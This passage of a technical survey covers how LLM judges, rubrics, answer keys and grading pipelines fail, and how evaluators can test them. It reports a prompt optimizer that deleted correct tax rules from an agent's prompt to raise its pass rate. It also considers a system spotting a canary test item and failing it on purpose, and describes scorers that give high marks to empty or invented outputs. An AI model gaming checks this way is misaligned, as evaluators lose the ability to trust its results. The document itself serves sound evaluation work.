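Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, investigated whether a judge's verdict depends on the answer as much as it should. They trained a classifier to predict the verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without the answer or the conversation. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and most of the criteria came from HealthBench. Most verdicts were the same, so always predicting the more common one would have been right 78% to 89% of the time on the main set. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "met" and "not met", for which guessing gives 50%. The classifier reached 80% to 88%. (Oddly, its results in cross-validation and on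 held-out data agree to three decimals on every measure, which would hardly ever happen by chance.)

A verdict can be predictable and still correct, since nearly every answer will meet a criterion that requires advice to see a doctor if symptoms get worse, and few will meet one that requires an exact dose. To test the judge more directly, Bagaria and colleagues asked another small model to write one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing, and both wrong in 17.8%. These results suggest that the judge was too weak, although some of the generated answers may have been faulty.

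They also reversed the criterion and kept the answer the same. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. This test is less convincing, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its reverse. For example, an answer that never mentions ambulances meets neither "advises calling an ambulance" nor "advises against calling an ambulance". In most of the cases counted against the judge, its verdict was "not met" both times, which may often have been correct. Clinicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, so all of these problems also occur with rubrics written by people.

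### Using one model's rubric with another judge

A team may have a strong model write a rubric once and then use a cheaper model as the judge. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) presents GER-Eval, a test of whether different models score answers alike when they share a rubric. The test measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the judges give identical scores and around 0 when their scores are unrelated.

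For replies in casual conversation, the judges agreed well on criteria written by a Llama model (0.73 to 0.81) and less evenly on those written by GPT-4o (0.40 to 0.78). For summaries of biomedical papers, agreement was between −0.02 and 0.19 with either model's rubric, and it was exactly zero on a criterion called "Terminology Use".

The judges tested by Siro and colleagues, all from the GPT-4o generation, seem to have been poor at grading biomedical summaries whoever wrote the rubric. When they applied human rubrics to such summaries, the correlation with human scores was at most 0.30, compared with about 0.8 for conversation. This suggests a simpler explanation for the biomedical results than the paper's conclusion that each model has its own "evaluation dialect".

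### Showing the model similar rubrics

If models don't know what experts look for, examples may help. Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested this on HealthBench in *RubricRAG*. For each new question, a program found 20 similar questions and added their physician-written rubrics to the prompt. The model, Qwen3-14B, then wrote a rubric for the new question.

The share of physician criteria that the model missed fell from 56.4% to 41.2%, and the unmatched share fell from 55.7% to 41.6%. The rubrics also became more repetitive. A rubric might reward an answer for recommending a transfer to hospital and also penalize it for failing to, so an answer that left out the recommendation would lose points twice.

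Dhole and Agichtein also graded the same answers with the model's rubrics and the physicians'. With the model's thinking mode on, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 without examples, 0.466 with random examples and 0.495 with similar ones. More than half of that improvement came from seeing any physician rubrics at all. Turning thinking mode off raised the correlation with similar examples to 0.545, so the full rise from 0.426 isn't due to the examples alone.

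### Penalties with the wrong sign

The average score in that study was 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics and −0.035 with the rubrics written without examples. Dhole and Agichtein describe the latter as generic, but the one printed in full also penalises answers for avoiding dangerous advice, which is a more serious fault. It concerns a woman in labour at a rural health post, and five of its ten criteria have negative points. One of these, worth −5, is "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The program adds the points for every criterion that an answer meets, so an answer that meets this one loses 5 points.

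All five negative criteria describe good behaviour in this way. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that does everything right scores 0. The rubric written with examples has only one such criterion out of twelve, so a perfect answer would score 47 out of 57, or 82%. If the mistake was common, it would explain much of the low average.

A schema can introduce a similar error into a rubric that was correct. Suppose an expert writes three criteria for the boiling-water question:

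- The answer explains that water boils when its vapour pressure equals the surrounding air pressure (+5).
- The answer states that air pressure is lower on a mountain (+3).
- The answer claims that food therefore cooks faster on a mountain (−6).

Food actually cooks more slowly there, because the boiling water is cooler. An answer that gets the physics right but adds the false claim meets all three criteria, so it earns 5 + 3 − 6 = 2 of 8 possible points, or 25%.

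Now suppose a model converts the rubric to JSON, and the schema describes the points like this:

```json
"points": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0}
```

The developer may have added the minimum to keep out nonsensical values. If the decoder enforces this minimum, the model can't write a minus sign and may well write 6 instead. If it does, the penalty becomes a reward and the maximum score rises from 8 to 14.

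| Answer | Penalty stored as −6 | Penalty stored as +6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct physics, plus the false claim about cooking | 2/8 = 25% | 14/14 = 100% |
| Correct physics only | 8/8 = 100% | 8/14 = 57% |

The worse answer now wins, even though the judge's every verdict is correct and the rubric passes the schema check. If the decoder had ignored the minimum and a later check had enforced it, the −6 would have caused a visible error.

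A safer schema keeps all points positive and uses a separate field to label each criterion as a reward or a penalty, so the scoring code sets the sign. That wouldn't prevent the fault in the health-post rubric, where the model attached a penalty to good behaviour. Grading an answer known to be perfect would reveal both faults, since that answer would score 57% under one rubric and 0% under the other.

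## Wrong answer keys, and what happens when models write or check them

An accurate judge still gives wrong grades if the answer key is wrong, and even well-known benchmarks have wrong keys. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. On December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint that identifies 63 wrong keys among 5,406 MMLU questions.

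### Sixty-nine disputed keys

Yue and Vance gave the questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option and the key had a different one, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance found that 29 of the other 35 were wrong and left six unresolved.

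The experts found that all 63 of the answer keys they could settle were wrong. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of those cases. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a different option from the models.

One disputed question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall, but all twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what the import subtracts from net exports.

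Some of MMLU's errors have simpler causes. Students collected the questions from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, found questions where the source gives B as the answer but MMLU gives C.

Truong points out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that checking every question by hand is expensive, so a method that reduces 5,406 questions to 69 is very useful. But the models unanimously opposed only 34 of the 85 keys in the set that MMLU-Redux had corrected. The method would have missed the other 51 (60%), because a question is left off the list if even one model agrees with its key.

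If unanimity detects 40% of wrong keys in general, the 63 it found imply a total of about 63 / 0.4 = 158, or 2.9% of the questions. This rough estimate may well be too low, because the human reviewers probably found the more obvious errors, which models are also more likely to detect.

### How much does agreement prove?

Models often choose the same wrong option, so twelve of them can all object to a key that is correct. If they made their mistakes independently, this would almost never happen, and a unanimous objection would practically prove that the key was wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Shuffling the answers across questions reduced this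 to 26% to 27%, the level expected by chance.

The three models unanimously contradicted the key on 134 questions, though on 17 of these only two models gave a readable answer. Degtiarev and colleagues treat the 134 as candidates for human review, not as errors. An earlier version of their program hid most of these conflicts because it sometimes filled in a model's answer from the key. A filled-in answer always agrees with the key, much as Wahi's fallback value of 3 always looked like a reasonable score. Fixing the fault multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven.

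Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 judges with human labels on three datasets. All 32 disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in the third, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Some of those labels may be wrong, and some of the items may be hard for every model, but the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

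Checking suspect questions by hand confirms only some wrong keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined every statistics exam question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys. One of them listed the right three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspect questions and found independent support for a wrong key in only one.

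A language model can also check answer keys. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical questions. It saw each question, its options and its key, but not the answers of the twelve models under study, and it had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined all 136 objections, of which 125 stood.

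All twelve models had failed 94 questions on which at least eight of them gave the same answer. The objection stood for 59 of these, or 63%, compared with at least 91% for MMLU. The lower figure makes sense because agreement among eight models is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve, though the subjects also differ.

Most of the objections concerned problems other than a plainly wrong key. On 445 questions that divided the four leading models, 60 objections stood. The audit classed 39 of those 60 questions as ambiguous, 15 as having an equally good alternative answer, 4 as having a wrong key and 2 as outdated. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking one tie.

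That stability is only partly reassuring, because the other 65 of the 125 were questions that all twelve models had missed or all twelve had solved, and removing such questions can't change a ranking. The auditor may also share the other models' mistakes, so a clinician still needs to review its objections.

### A missing string that became a label

A key can also go wrong after a person has written it correctly. For Wahi's contract-review tests, human reviewers had decided whether each clause broke the rules ("violative") and explained why. A program converted their feedback into the key by looking for a particular string in each record's metadata. When the string was missing, the program recorded "non-violative", even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. Wahi doesn't show the code, but one line would be enough:

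```python
label = "violative" if "VIOLATION" in metadata else "non-violative"
```

This is another fallback value, but this time it is in the key, so it affects every model graded with that key.

In one case, an agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, and the program labelled it compliant. The AI agent under test correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer, which was rewriting the agent's prompt to raise its pass rate, responded by deleting the tax rules from the prompt. The agent then scored higher but was worse at reviewing contracts.

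Wahi's rule is to keep a change only if the pass rate has not fallen. The rule can't prevent this error, because the faulty label raises the pass rate. The loader has to reject any record with no explicit decision. A dictionary lookup like the one for verdict labels would raise an exception, and somebody could then read the reviewer's comment.

Comparing several models' answers with the key would probably have exposed this fault too. The label was wrong because of a missing string, an error unrelated to what models know about tax clauses, so most competent models would have given a different answer. The same is true of an answer copied as C instead of B. Agreement among models works best for finding accidental errors like these.

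### Keys written by models

When a model writes an answer key, the errors in it are more likely to be ones that other models would make. Estimates of how common errors are in such keys vary widely. MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, came with reference answers by GPT-4 for its 40 maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues checked these answers in *No Free Labels* (2025) and found that 15 (37.5%) were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

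Answer keys written by models newer than GPT-4 can be much better. For *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), a specialist in each field solved a random sample of model-written problems and compared their answers with the key. The error rate was 3% in machine learning and 0% in finance.

Those problems each have one correct answer. Models do worse when a key has to list every acceptable answer, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. In one test, a model saw a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or wrote out all those that met the rule. Chen and colleagues scored both with the F1 measure:

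F1 = 2 × correct entries / (entries in the key + entries that should be in it)

A perfect list has an F1 of 1. If six words meet the rule and the model lists four words, three of which are correct, its F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6.

When Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered without reasoning first, F1 rose with model size from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging whether a single word fit a rule, but only from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing words that fit. The models understood the rule, because when they wrote it as a short program, the program scored about 0.99. Reasoning reduced GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.259 to 0.008. But it didn't reliably help when models wrote tests for code, where the specification can't be restated as a simple rule.

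The most common mistake was leaving out a valid answer. In a deployed system with 43,227 scored items, omissions outnumbered wrong entries by about ten to one, although that count depends on a model's judgment. Omissions are also harder to catch in review, as were the missing rubric criteria in RubricBench. When Chen and colleagues planted both kinds of error in keys, model reviewers detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as omissions, or about three times as often after subtracting false alarms on clean keys.

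An incomplete key makes grading too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges compared 624 answers with reference answers. They wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, and most of the wrong rejections happened because the references were incomplete. An answer that matches the reference is therefore nearly always right, but one that doesn't match may need another check. For 26 correct answers that the references didn't cover, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

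### Can a judge grade what it can't answer?

An evaluator might avoid wrong keys by giving the judge no key. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with 1,200 model answers, mostly to finance questions, that human experts had marked as correct or incorrect. They also recorded whether each judge could answer each question itself. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts on which of two answers was correct, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

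| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, the judges graded poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A human-written reference answer solved most of the problem. The judges were older models. Newer ones can answer more of the questions, but evaluators also write harder benchmarks for them.

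The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, using its verified answers as references gave an average kappa of 0.61 across five judges, against 0.69 for human references, a difference within the margins of error. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with one deliberately altered to be wrong, so a wrong reference was worse than none. A reference taken from a different question didn't cause this drop, presumably because the judges could tell it was irrelevant.

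A correct reference can also mislead a judge if it is only one of many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on problems with one right answer. On summaries, a reference seemed to make the judge object to correct sentences, though this result depended on the scoring method.

### Judges that overrule the key

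Judges don't always follow the key they receive. Krumdick and colleagues saw one judge identify a reference as wrong and grade the answer correctly anyway. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones to measure how often judges depart from the reference. In one question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, or with a person who had never played football. The judge then graded one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. It was told to go by the reference, so it should have accepted only the second answer.

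These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, with replacements drawn at random from other questions:

| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. The judges' most common failure was rejecting answers that matched the false reference, so GPT-4o may have come close to rejecting everything. It would then reject true answers because they contradict the reference, and answers that match the reference because they are false.

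Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of such judges. Their GPT-5 results don't support that, since the model's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. For an evaluator, a judge that follows the key is usually better, especially when the key contains facts more recent than the judge's training. But it also applies the key's errors. A judge that follows the key less closely may correct some of them, though only on questions it can answer correctly itself.

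### When models share the key's error

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 50 wrong keys. One model answers every question correctly. A second model is right on 930 of the 950 questions with correct keys. On the other 50, it gives the same wrong answer as the key 40 times and the right answer 10 times.

| | Perfect model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, sound keys | 950 | 930 |
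| Right answers, wrong keys | 50 | 10 |
| Answers that repeat the key's error | 0 | 40 |
| True accuracy | 1,000 / 1,000 = 100% | 940 / 1,000 = 94% |
| Score against the key | 950 / 1,000 = 95% | 970 / 1,000 = 97% |

The worse model wins by two points. In general, let *w* be the share of wrong keys. On the questions with wrong keys, let *s* be the rate at which the model repeats the key's error and *r* the rate at which it is right. Then:

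score − true accuracy = *w* × (*s* − *r*)

This is 0.05 × (0 − 1) = −0.05 for the perfect model and 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +0.03 for the second.

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) defends model-written keys on the grounds that systematic errors in the reference answers affect all models equally and so don't distort the ranking. The formula shows that this is true only if *s* − *r* is the same for every model. It probably isn't when one of the tested models wrote the key or is closely related to the model that did, because such a tested model is more likely to repeat the key's errors.

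The paper also argues that at least one frontier model would have contradicted a wrong reference, which is often true, as the MMLU study shows, but not always. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) put 59 questions to five models, each question having a different answer in a document as first published than in its official correction. All five models gave the corrected answer on six questions and the erroneous one on three. On those three, none of the models would have contradicted a key with the erroneous answer, and all five would have contradicted a correct key. An evaluator who replaced disputed keys with the models' answer would then have introduced three errors. These questions were chosen because the documents had contained mistakes, so shared errors are presumably rarer elsewhere.

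Agreement among models is therefore a good way to choose which keys a person should check, but it shouldn't determine the right answer. A ranking can still be wrong after a person carefully checks the disputed keys. In the example, both models contradict the key on only 10 of the 50 faulty questions. Correcting those 10 keys raises the perfect model to 96% and the second model to 98%, so the worse model still leads.

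To find the other 40, someone has to check keys that the models don't jointly dispute. There are 990 of these, and a random sample of 100 would contain about four wrong ones, with less than a 2% chance of containing none. The person checking should work from the original sources and answer each question before looking at the key. If four of the 100 are wrong, by the formula each model's score could be off by about four points in either direction, so a two-point lead doesn't show which model is better.

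## Testing a grading pipeline before trusting it

An evaluator can find many faults in a pipeline without statistics by giving it inputs whose correct result is obvious and counting the outputs. The first six checks below come before the main run, and the last two happen alongside it. The order matters because, for example, if a test item gets the wrong grade, it's hard to tell whether the judge is at fault unless someone has already tested the parser.

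### 1. Keep every raw output

The program should save each judge output exactly as it arrived, before the parser changes anything. It should store these details with it:

- the full prompt, with all the gaps in the template filled in
- the schema
- the settings, such as the temperature and the length limit
- the model version that the service reported
- the parser version
- the reason the output ended (finished, length limit or refusal)

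With these records, a developer can repair the parser without calling the judge again. *SEPAL* (2026), a method for combining several models' answers, used a parser whose rule for yes/no questions was too narrow. The researchers corrected the rule and re-scored every affected output from storage. Each results file also records the parser version that produced it.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) logged the same kind of information when they audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark told the software to stop generating at the first line break. Qwen3.6 wrote a line break in its reasoning before reaching an answer, so its outputs were empty. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before the parser looked for an answer, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. The fault is obvious in the raw outputs,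 but anyone who saw only the scores could mistake it for a very weak model.

Saved outputs help only if somebody reads them. Besides a random sample, the shortest and longest outputs are worth reading, because empty and cut-off outputs are usually among them.

### 2. Feed the parser outputs written by hand

The parser should return a verdict when there is one and raise an explicit error when there isn't. For the boiling-water schema, a short test covers the common failures:

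```python
NO_VERDICT = [
    '',                                                  # empty
    '{"explanation": "The reply mentions',               # cut off
    '[{"explanation": "...", "criteria_met": true}]',    # list
    'I cannot help with this request.',                  # refusal
    '{"explanation": "...", "criteria_met": "partly"}',  # unknown label
]

for output in NO_VERDICT:
    try:
        read_verdict(output)
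    except NoVerdict:
        continue
    raise AssertionError(f"Accepted: {output}")
```

The test accepts only `NoVerdict`, an error type that the developer defines. An accidental crash, such as one caused by looking up a field name in a list, fails the test because other code might catch the crash and record a default score. The developer also needs two valid outputs, one true and one false, because a parser that rejected everything would pass the test above. The developer can choose whether the parser rejects the word "false" in quotation marks or reads it as false, but the parser must never return true for it.

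Real failures suggest further test cases. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) asked seven judges for a single whole number and sorted the outputs that its parser couldn't use. Some outputs gave the grade in words ("Score: high"), a number off the scale, such as 0 or 11, or a range, such as "7–8". Others reached the length limit before giving a score. Grades in words and cut-off outputs together made up more than half of the failures for every judge. A parser that takes the first number it finds would turn "7–8" into 7. The tests for *SEPAL* also include explanations that mention "yes" or "no" in passing without giving a final answer, where a parser could mistake the word for the answer.

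The test should follow each output through to its score. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) labels an unreadable verdict "unknown", but a later step converts "unknown" to 0.0, the score for a failure.

Hand-written test outputs contain only the mistakes that the developer thought of. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) studied a small model that classifies security logs. The parser searched for "THREAT_TYPE", ignoring case, but the model wrote "Threat Type" with a space, so the parser missed all 50 predictions and reported 0% accuracy without raising an error. A more tolerant parser gave 76% on the same outputs. A test written from the official template would have passed, because the developer would have typed the underscore. The developer should add each new kind of output from the judge to the tests.

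### 3. Grade planted cases

A *planted case* is a test item with a predetermined correct grade, which the evaluator mixes in with the real ones. It goes through the same template, judge and parser. For the criterion about vapour pressure, three planted answers might be:

- Right: "Water boils when its vapour pressure reaches the pressure of the air, and that is lower up there."
- Wrong: "Mountain air is colder, so the water boils sooner."
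- Borderline: "There is less air pressing down, so the vapour can push back sooner."

The evaluator has to decide in advance whether the third answer meets the criterion. If two people can't agree, the criterion is too vague, and they have learned this before paying for any judge calls.

Wrong cases are much more informative in pairs with right ones. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took records of AI agents working correctly in a simulated hospital system and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six judges assessed the originals and the copies separately. Ghafouri's measure is:

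discrimination = (pairs where the judge flags only the faulty copy − pairs where it flags only the original) / all pairs

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. If an error left the final answer unchanged, the original and the faulty copy looked identical to the judges, so they could catch it only by luck. Their discrimination on these errors was −0.01, meaning they flagged originals and copies about equally often. Anyone who looked only at the faulty copies would have concluded that the judges caught about half of these errors. When the judges could see the agent's actions and the hospital system's responses, discrimination rose to about 0.8, and they flagged only 6% to 8% of correct records.

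Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering fields or adding a zero after a decimal, to check whether judges react even to changes that don't matter. Planted cases can also test ordinary grading code. The benchmark's rule-based grader accepted all 38 records with a skipped laboratory check.

*EngTrace* (2025) applied the pairing to single steps of engineering calculations. It planted 60 one-digit errors and 60 misstated rules or formulas, and counted an error as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and accepted the original.

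*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), which planted errors in software diagrams, warns that easy errors can dominate an average over all planted cases and make a judge look better than it is at catching subtle ones. The evaluator should therefore list the results by type of error. In Ghafouri's study, wrongly reported clinical values were the hardest type to catch, and a judge tuned for medicine was the only one to miss dangerous overdoses. Even this breakdown doesn't give the judge's error rate on real answers, which may contain mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Estimating that rate requires a sample of real answers labelled by humans.

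### 4. Add a case that no honest answer can pass

Wahi recommends adding one more planted case to each test suite, with a key that no honest answer could satisfy. In the science benchmark, the key for a question about tides might require the word "marmalade". Because every honest answer fails this case, a perfect score on the suite prompts Wahi's system to check for leaked answers before anyone accepts the result. The idea came from a badly written key that was accidentally impossible to satisfy and once exposed such a leak.

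The evaluator should check the result on this case directly rather than wait for a perfect total, because a model that has seen the key may still fail other items. A pass can also mean that the judge is ignoring the key and approving any sensible answer, so the evaluator has to investigate either way. The evaluator should also leave the case out of the reported score. In a suite of 47, including it would limit a model that hasn't seen the key to 46/47, or 97.9%.

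This check misses a leak that doesn't include the impossible case. Wahi acknowledges that a system could also recognise the impossible case and fail it on purpose, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

### 5. Swap in a wrong key

The evaluator can test whether the answer key affects the grades by replacing it with a false one on a few items. Suppose the false key is that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain. The judge should then pass an answer that agrees with this key and fail the answer it passed before. Both checks are needed, because a judge that rejected every answer would satisfy the second.

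If none of the grades change, the program may be at fault. A misspelt variable name can leave the key blank in the template, and a capable judge will then grade sensibly from its own knowledge. If only some grades change, the judge is probably using its own knowledge instead of the key. Lee and colleagues found that judges' accuracy hardly fell when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. It fell further when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. So the judges could do the task, but relied on their own knowledge over the key.

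A few questions about invented facts, such as the colour of the door at a railway station that doesn't exist, help to show whether the judge is overriding the answer key or the program is failing to send it. The judge's training can't have given it a conflicting answer to these questions, so if the grades still don't follow the key, the program probably isn't sending it.

Rewriting the prompt is unlikely to fix a judge that overrides the answer key. Lee and colleagues tried detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and none of them solved the problem. Switching to another judge may help, since GPT-5 followed false references almost as well as true ones. Swapping in false keys can show that the pipeline uses the keys it is given, but not that the real keys are correct.

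### 6. Score a constant judge and an empty answer

The developer can replace the judge with a function that always returns the same verdict and run the rest of the pipeline unchanged. A useful judge has to beat the resulting score. On the coherence task in JudgeSense, always answering 4 matches 34.8% of the human ratings, and only six of the 25 judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested got above 40%.

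A constant judge also tests the arithmetic. On the rubric with three criteria worth +5, +3 and −6 points, a judge that always answers "met" should give every reply 2 of 8 points. A score of 14 out of 14 would show that the minus sign had been lost. But a constant judge can't reveal a fault that affects only some items, such as a verdict attached to the wrong answer.

The reverse test keeps the real judge and submits an answer with no content. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some requests, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, should leave the database unchanged, so the benchmark scores inaction the same as a correct refusal. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports the same check on its own benchmark, where a do-nothing agent that sent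 one fixed reply passed 0 of 397 tasks.

A rubric can also reward an empty answer. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a grading library in which a rubric made up only of penalties starts at full marks, a score of 1, and subtracts points for each error. An empty answer contains no errors, so it would keep the full score. The judge can also reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and in the paper's experiments the program normally skipped such criteria. If it skips every criterion, the score is 0, even though the judge found no fault.

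An evaluator should test a grading pipeline with a fluent, false answer as well as a blank one, because a pipeline that gives a blank answer zero may still fail to recognise good content. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested the scorer of a benchmark in which agents collect trade records. The scorer, which is ordinary code, compared the number of records with the number the agent said it had submitted, but didn't check whether the records were true. An empty file with tidy supporting information scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

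### 7. Make the counts add up

Once the main run starts, the program should check that three equations hold:

- sent = received + failed requests
- received = parsed + unreadable
- scored = parsed

If the number scored is larger than the number parsed, some items received scores without a parsed verdict. The number sent must also match the known size of the dataset, because the counts in an empty log are all zero and so agree with each other. Bellibatlu and colleagues apply the same principle to the 32 automatic checks on their dataset, counting a check as failed if it can't read its data.

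The program should compare item identifiers as well as totals, because totals still balance if it scores one item twice and loses another. It should also record why each verdict is missing. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a test of small models on maths, separates wrong answers, answers that its parser couldn't find and requests that failed. It counts all three as incorrect, but the separate categories let a reader undo that choice. Parsing failures can be frequent, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped 17% of responses on average because its patterns couldn't extract an answer or a confidence level.

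Overall counts can hide a failure that affects only one model's answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser failed on 97.6% of the smallest EuroLLM model's answers to one science test and on none of the next larger model's. The program should therefore keep separate counts for each model and task.

The evaluator should also look for a zero where some cases must exist, like the missing INCORRECT verdicts in the trivia study. In Garware and Zisad's case, the parser extracted no threat types but read the severity field normally, with 58% accuracy under both parsers. A model that can rate an attack's severity is very unlikely to get every threat type wrong, so the contrast points to the parser. The evaluator can't use counts to find verdicts that are readable but wrong.

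### 8. Decide in advance what stops the run

Ayyagari ran a small trial of each judge before the main grading, and stopped the run when parse failures passed 1% (0.5% after the first repetition).

The right limit on unreadable verdicts depends on the differences the evaluation has to detect. The possible range of a model's pass rate is as wide as its share of unreadable verdicts, so a 3% share can reverse a two-point lead, but 0.5% for each model can't. The limit should apply to each model separately. If ten models answer the same questions and one has 8% unreadable verdicts while the others have none, the overall share is 0.8%, and the run would continue under a 1% limit on the total.

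The failure count has to include caught exceptions. Even then, a limit on parse failures won't catch a judge that returns valid JSON with bad verdicts.

### Re-reading stored answers with a second model

When a strict parser has rejected many outputs, a second language model can search them for answers the parser missed. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* documents a large example from a benchmark in which 18 models measure and locate features in medical images. The benchmark's original parser accepted an answer only between two specific tags, so it rejected correct measurements in bold type or in a mathematical box. The rejected responses came from the models under test, but the method works equally well on a judge's stored outputs.

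| Task | Responses | Rejected by the original parser | Highest rate for one model | Answers found before | Answers found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour size | 43,938 | 23.0% | 85% | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 26.2% | 90.8% | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 6.6% | 40.0% | 93.4% | 98.4% |

The last two columns show how often the pipeline found an answer, but many of those answers may be wrong. For Llama 3.2 11B, the worst case on tumours, the share rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, so almost all of its apparent failures to answer were formatting problems.

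The second reader, a Gemma 4 model, gets neither the image nor the correct answer, so it can't favour correct responses. It has to quote the sentence that contains the answer. The program then finds the quotation in the original response and reads the digits from there, so the reader can't introduce a number that isn't in the response.

The second reader can still choose the wrong number. If a response gives a first estimate and later corrects it, both figures are in the text, so either passes the quotation check. The program also keeps every answer that the original parser found, so the second reader can't correct the parser's mistakes. Neither method gave a usable result for about 0.4% of responses. MedVision therefore calls the improvement a minimum, but this is true only if the second reader adds no false answers.

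MedVision has the model re-read all the responses, including those the original parser could handle, and compares the two readings. Its documentation doesn't give the result. Even a high rate of agreement would come mostly from tidy responses, while the model is needed for the untidy ones. A better test would be to check some of the recovered answers by hand and to add test responses that contain numbers but no final answer.

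The second reading isn't fully repeatable either, for the same numerical reasons as any other model output, so MedVision advises publishing the stored readings. Each reading is stored with a fingerprint of its prompt and length limit, and the program will not combine readings with different fingerprints.

Whether the recovered answers should count depends on what the benchmark measures. None of the eight benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited treats following the format as part of the skill being tested. If format is part of the task, the strict score, which excludes recovered answers, is the right one. MedVision reports both the strict score and the score with recovered answers included.

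### An audit of 200 items

Suppose a team has 188 answers to grade as pass or fail and mixes in 12 planted cases, for a total of 200. The team skips the parser tests and sets no stopping limit. The program reports 112 passes and 88 fails, a pass rate of 56%.

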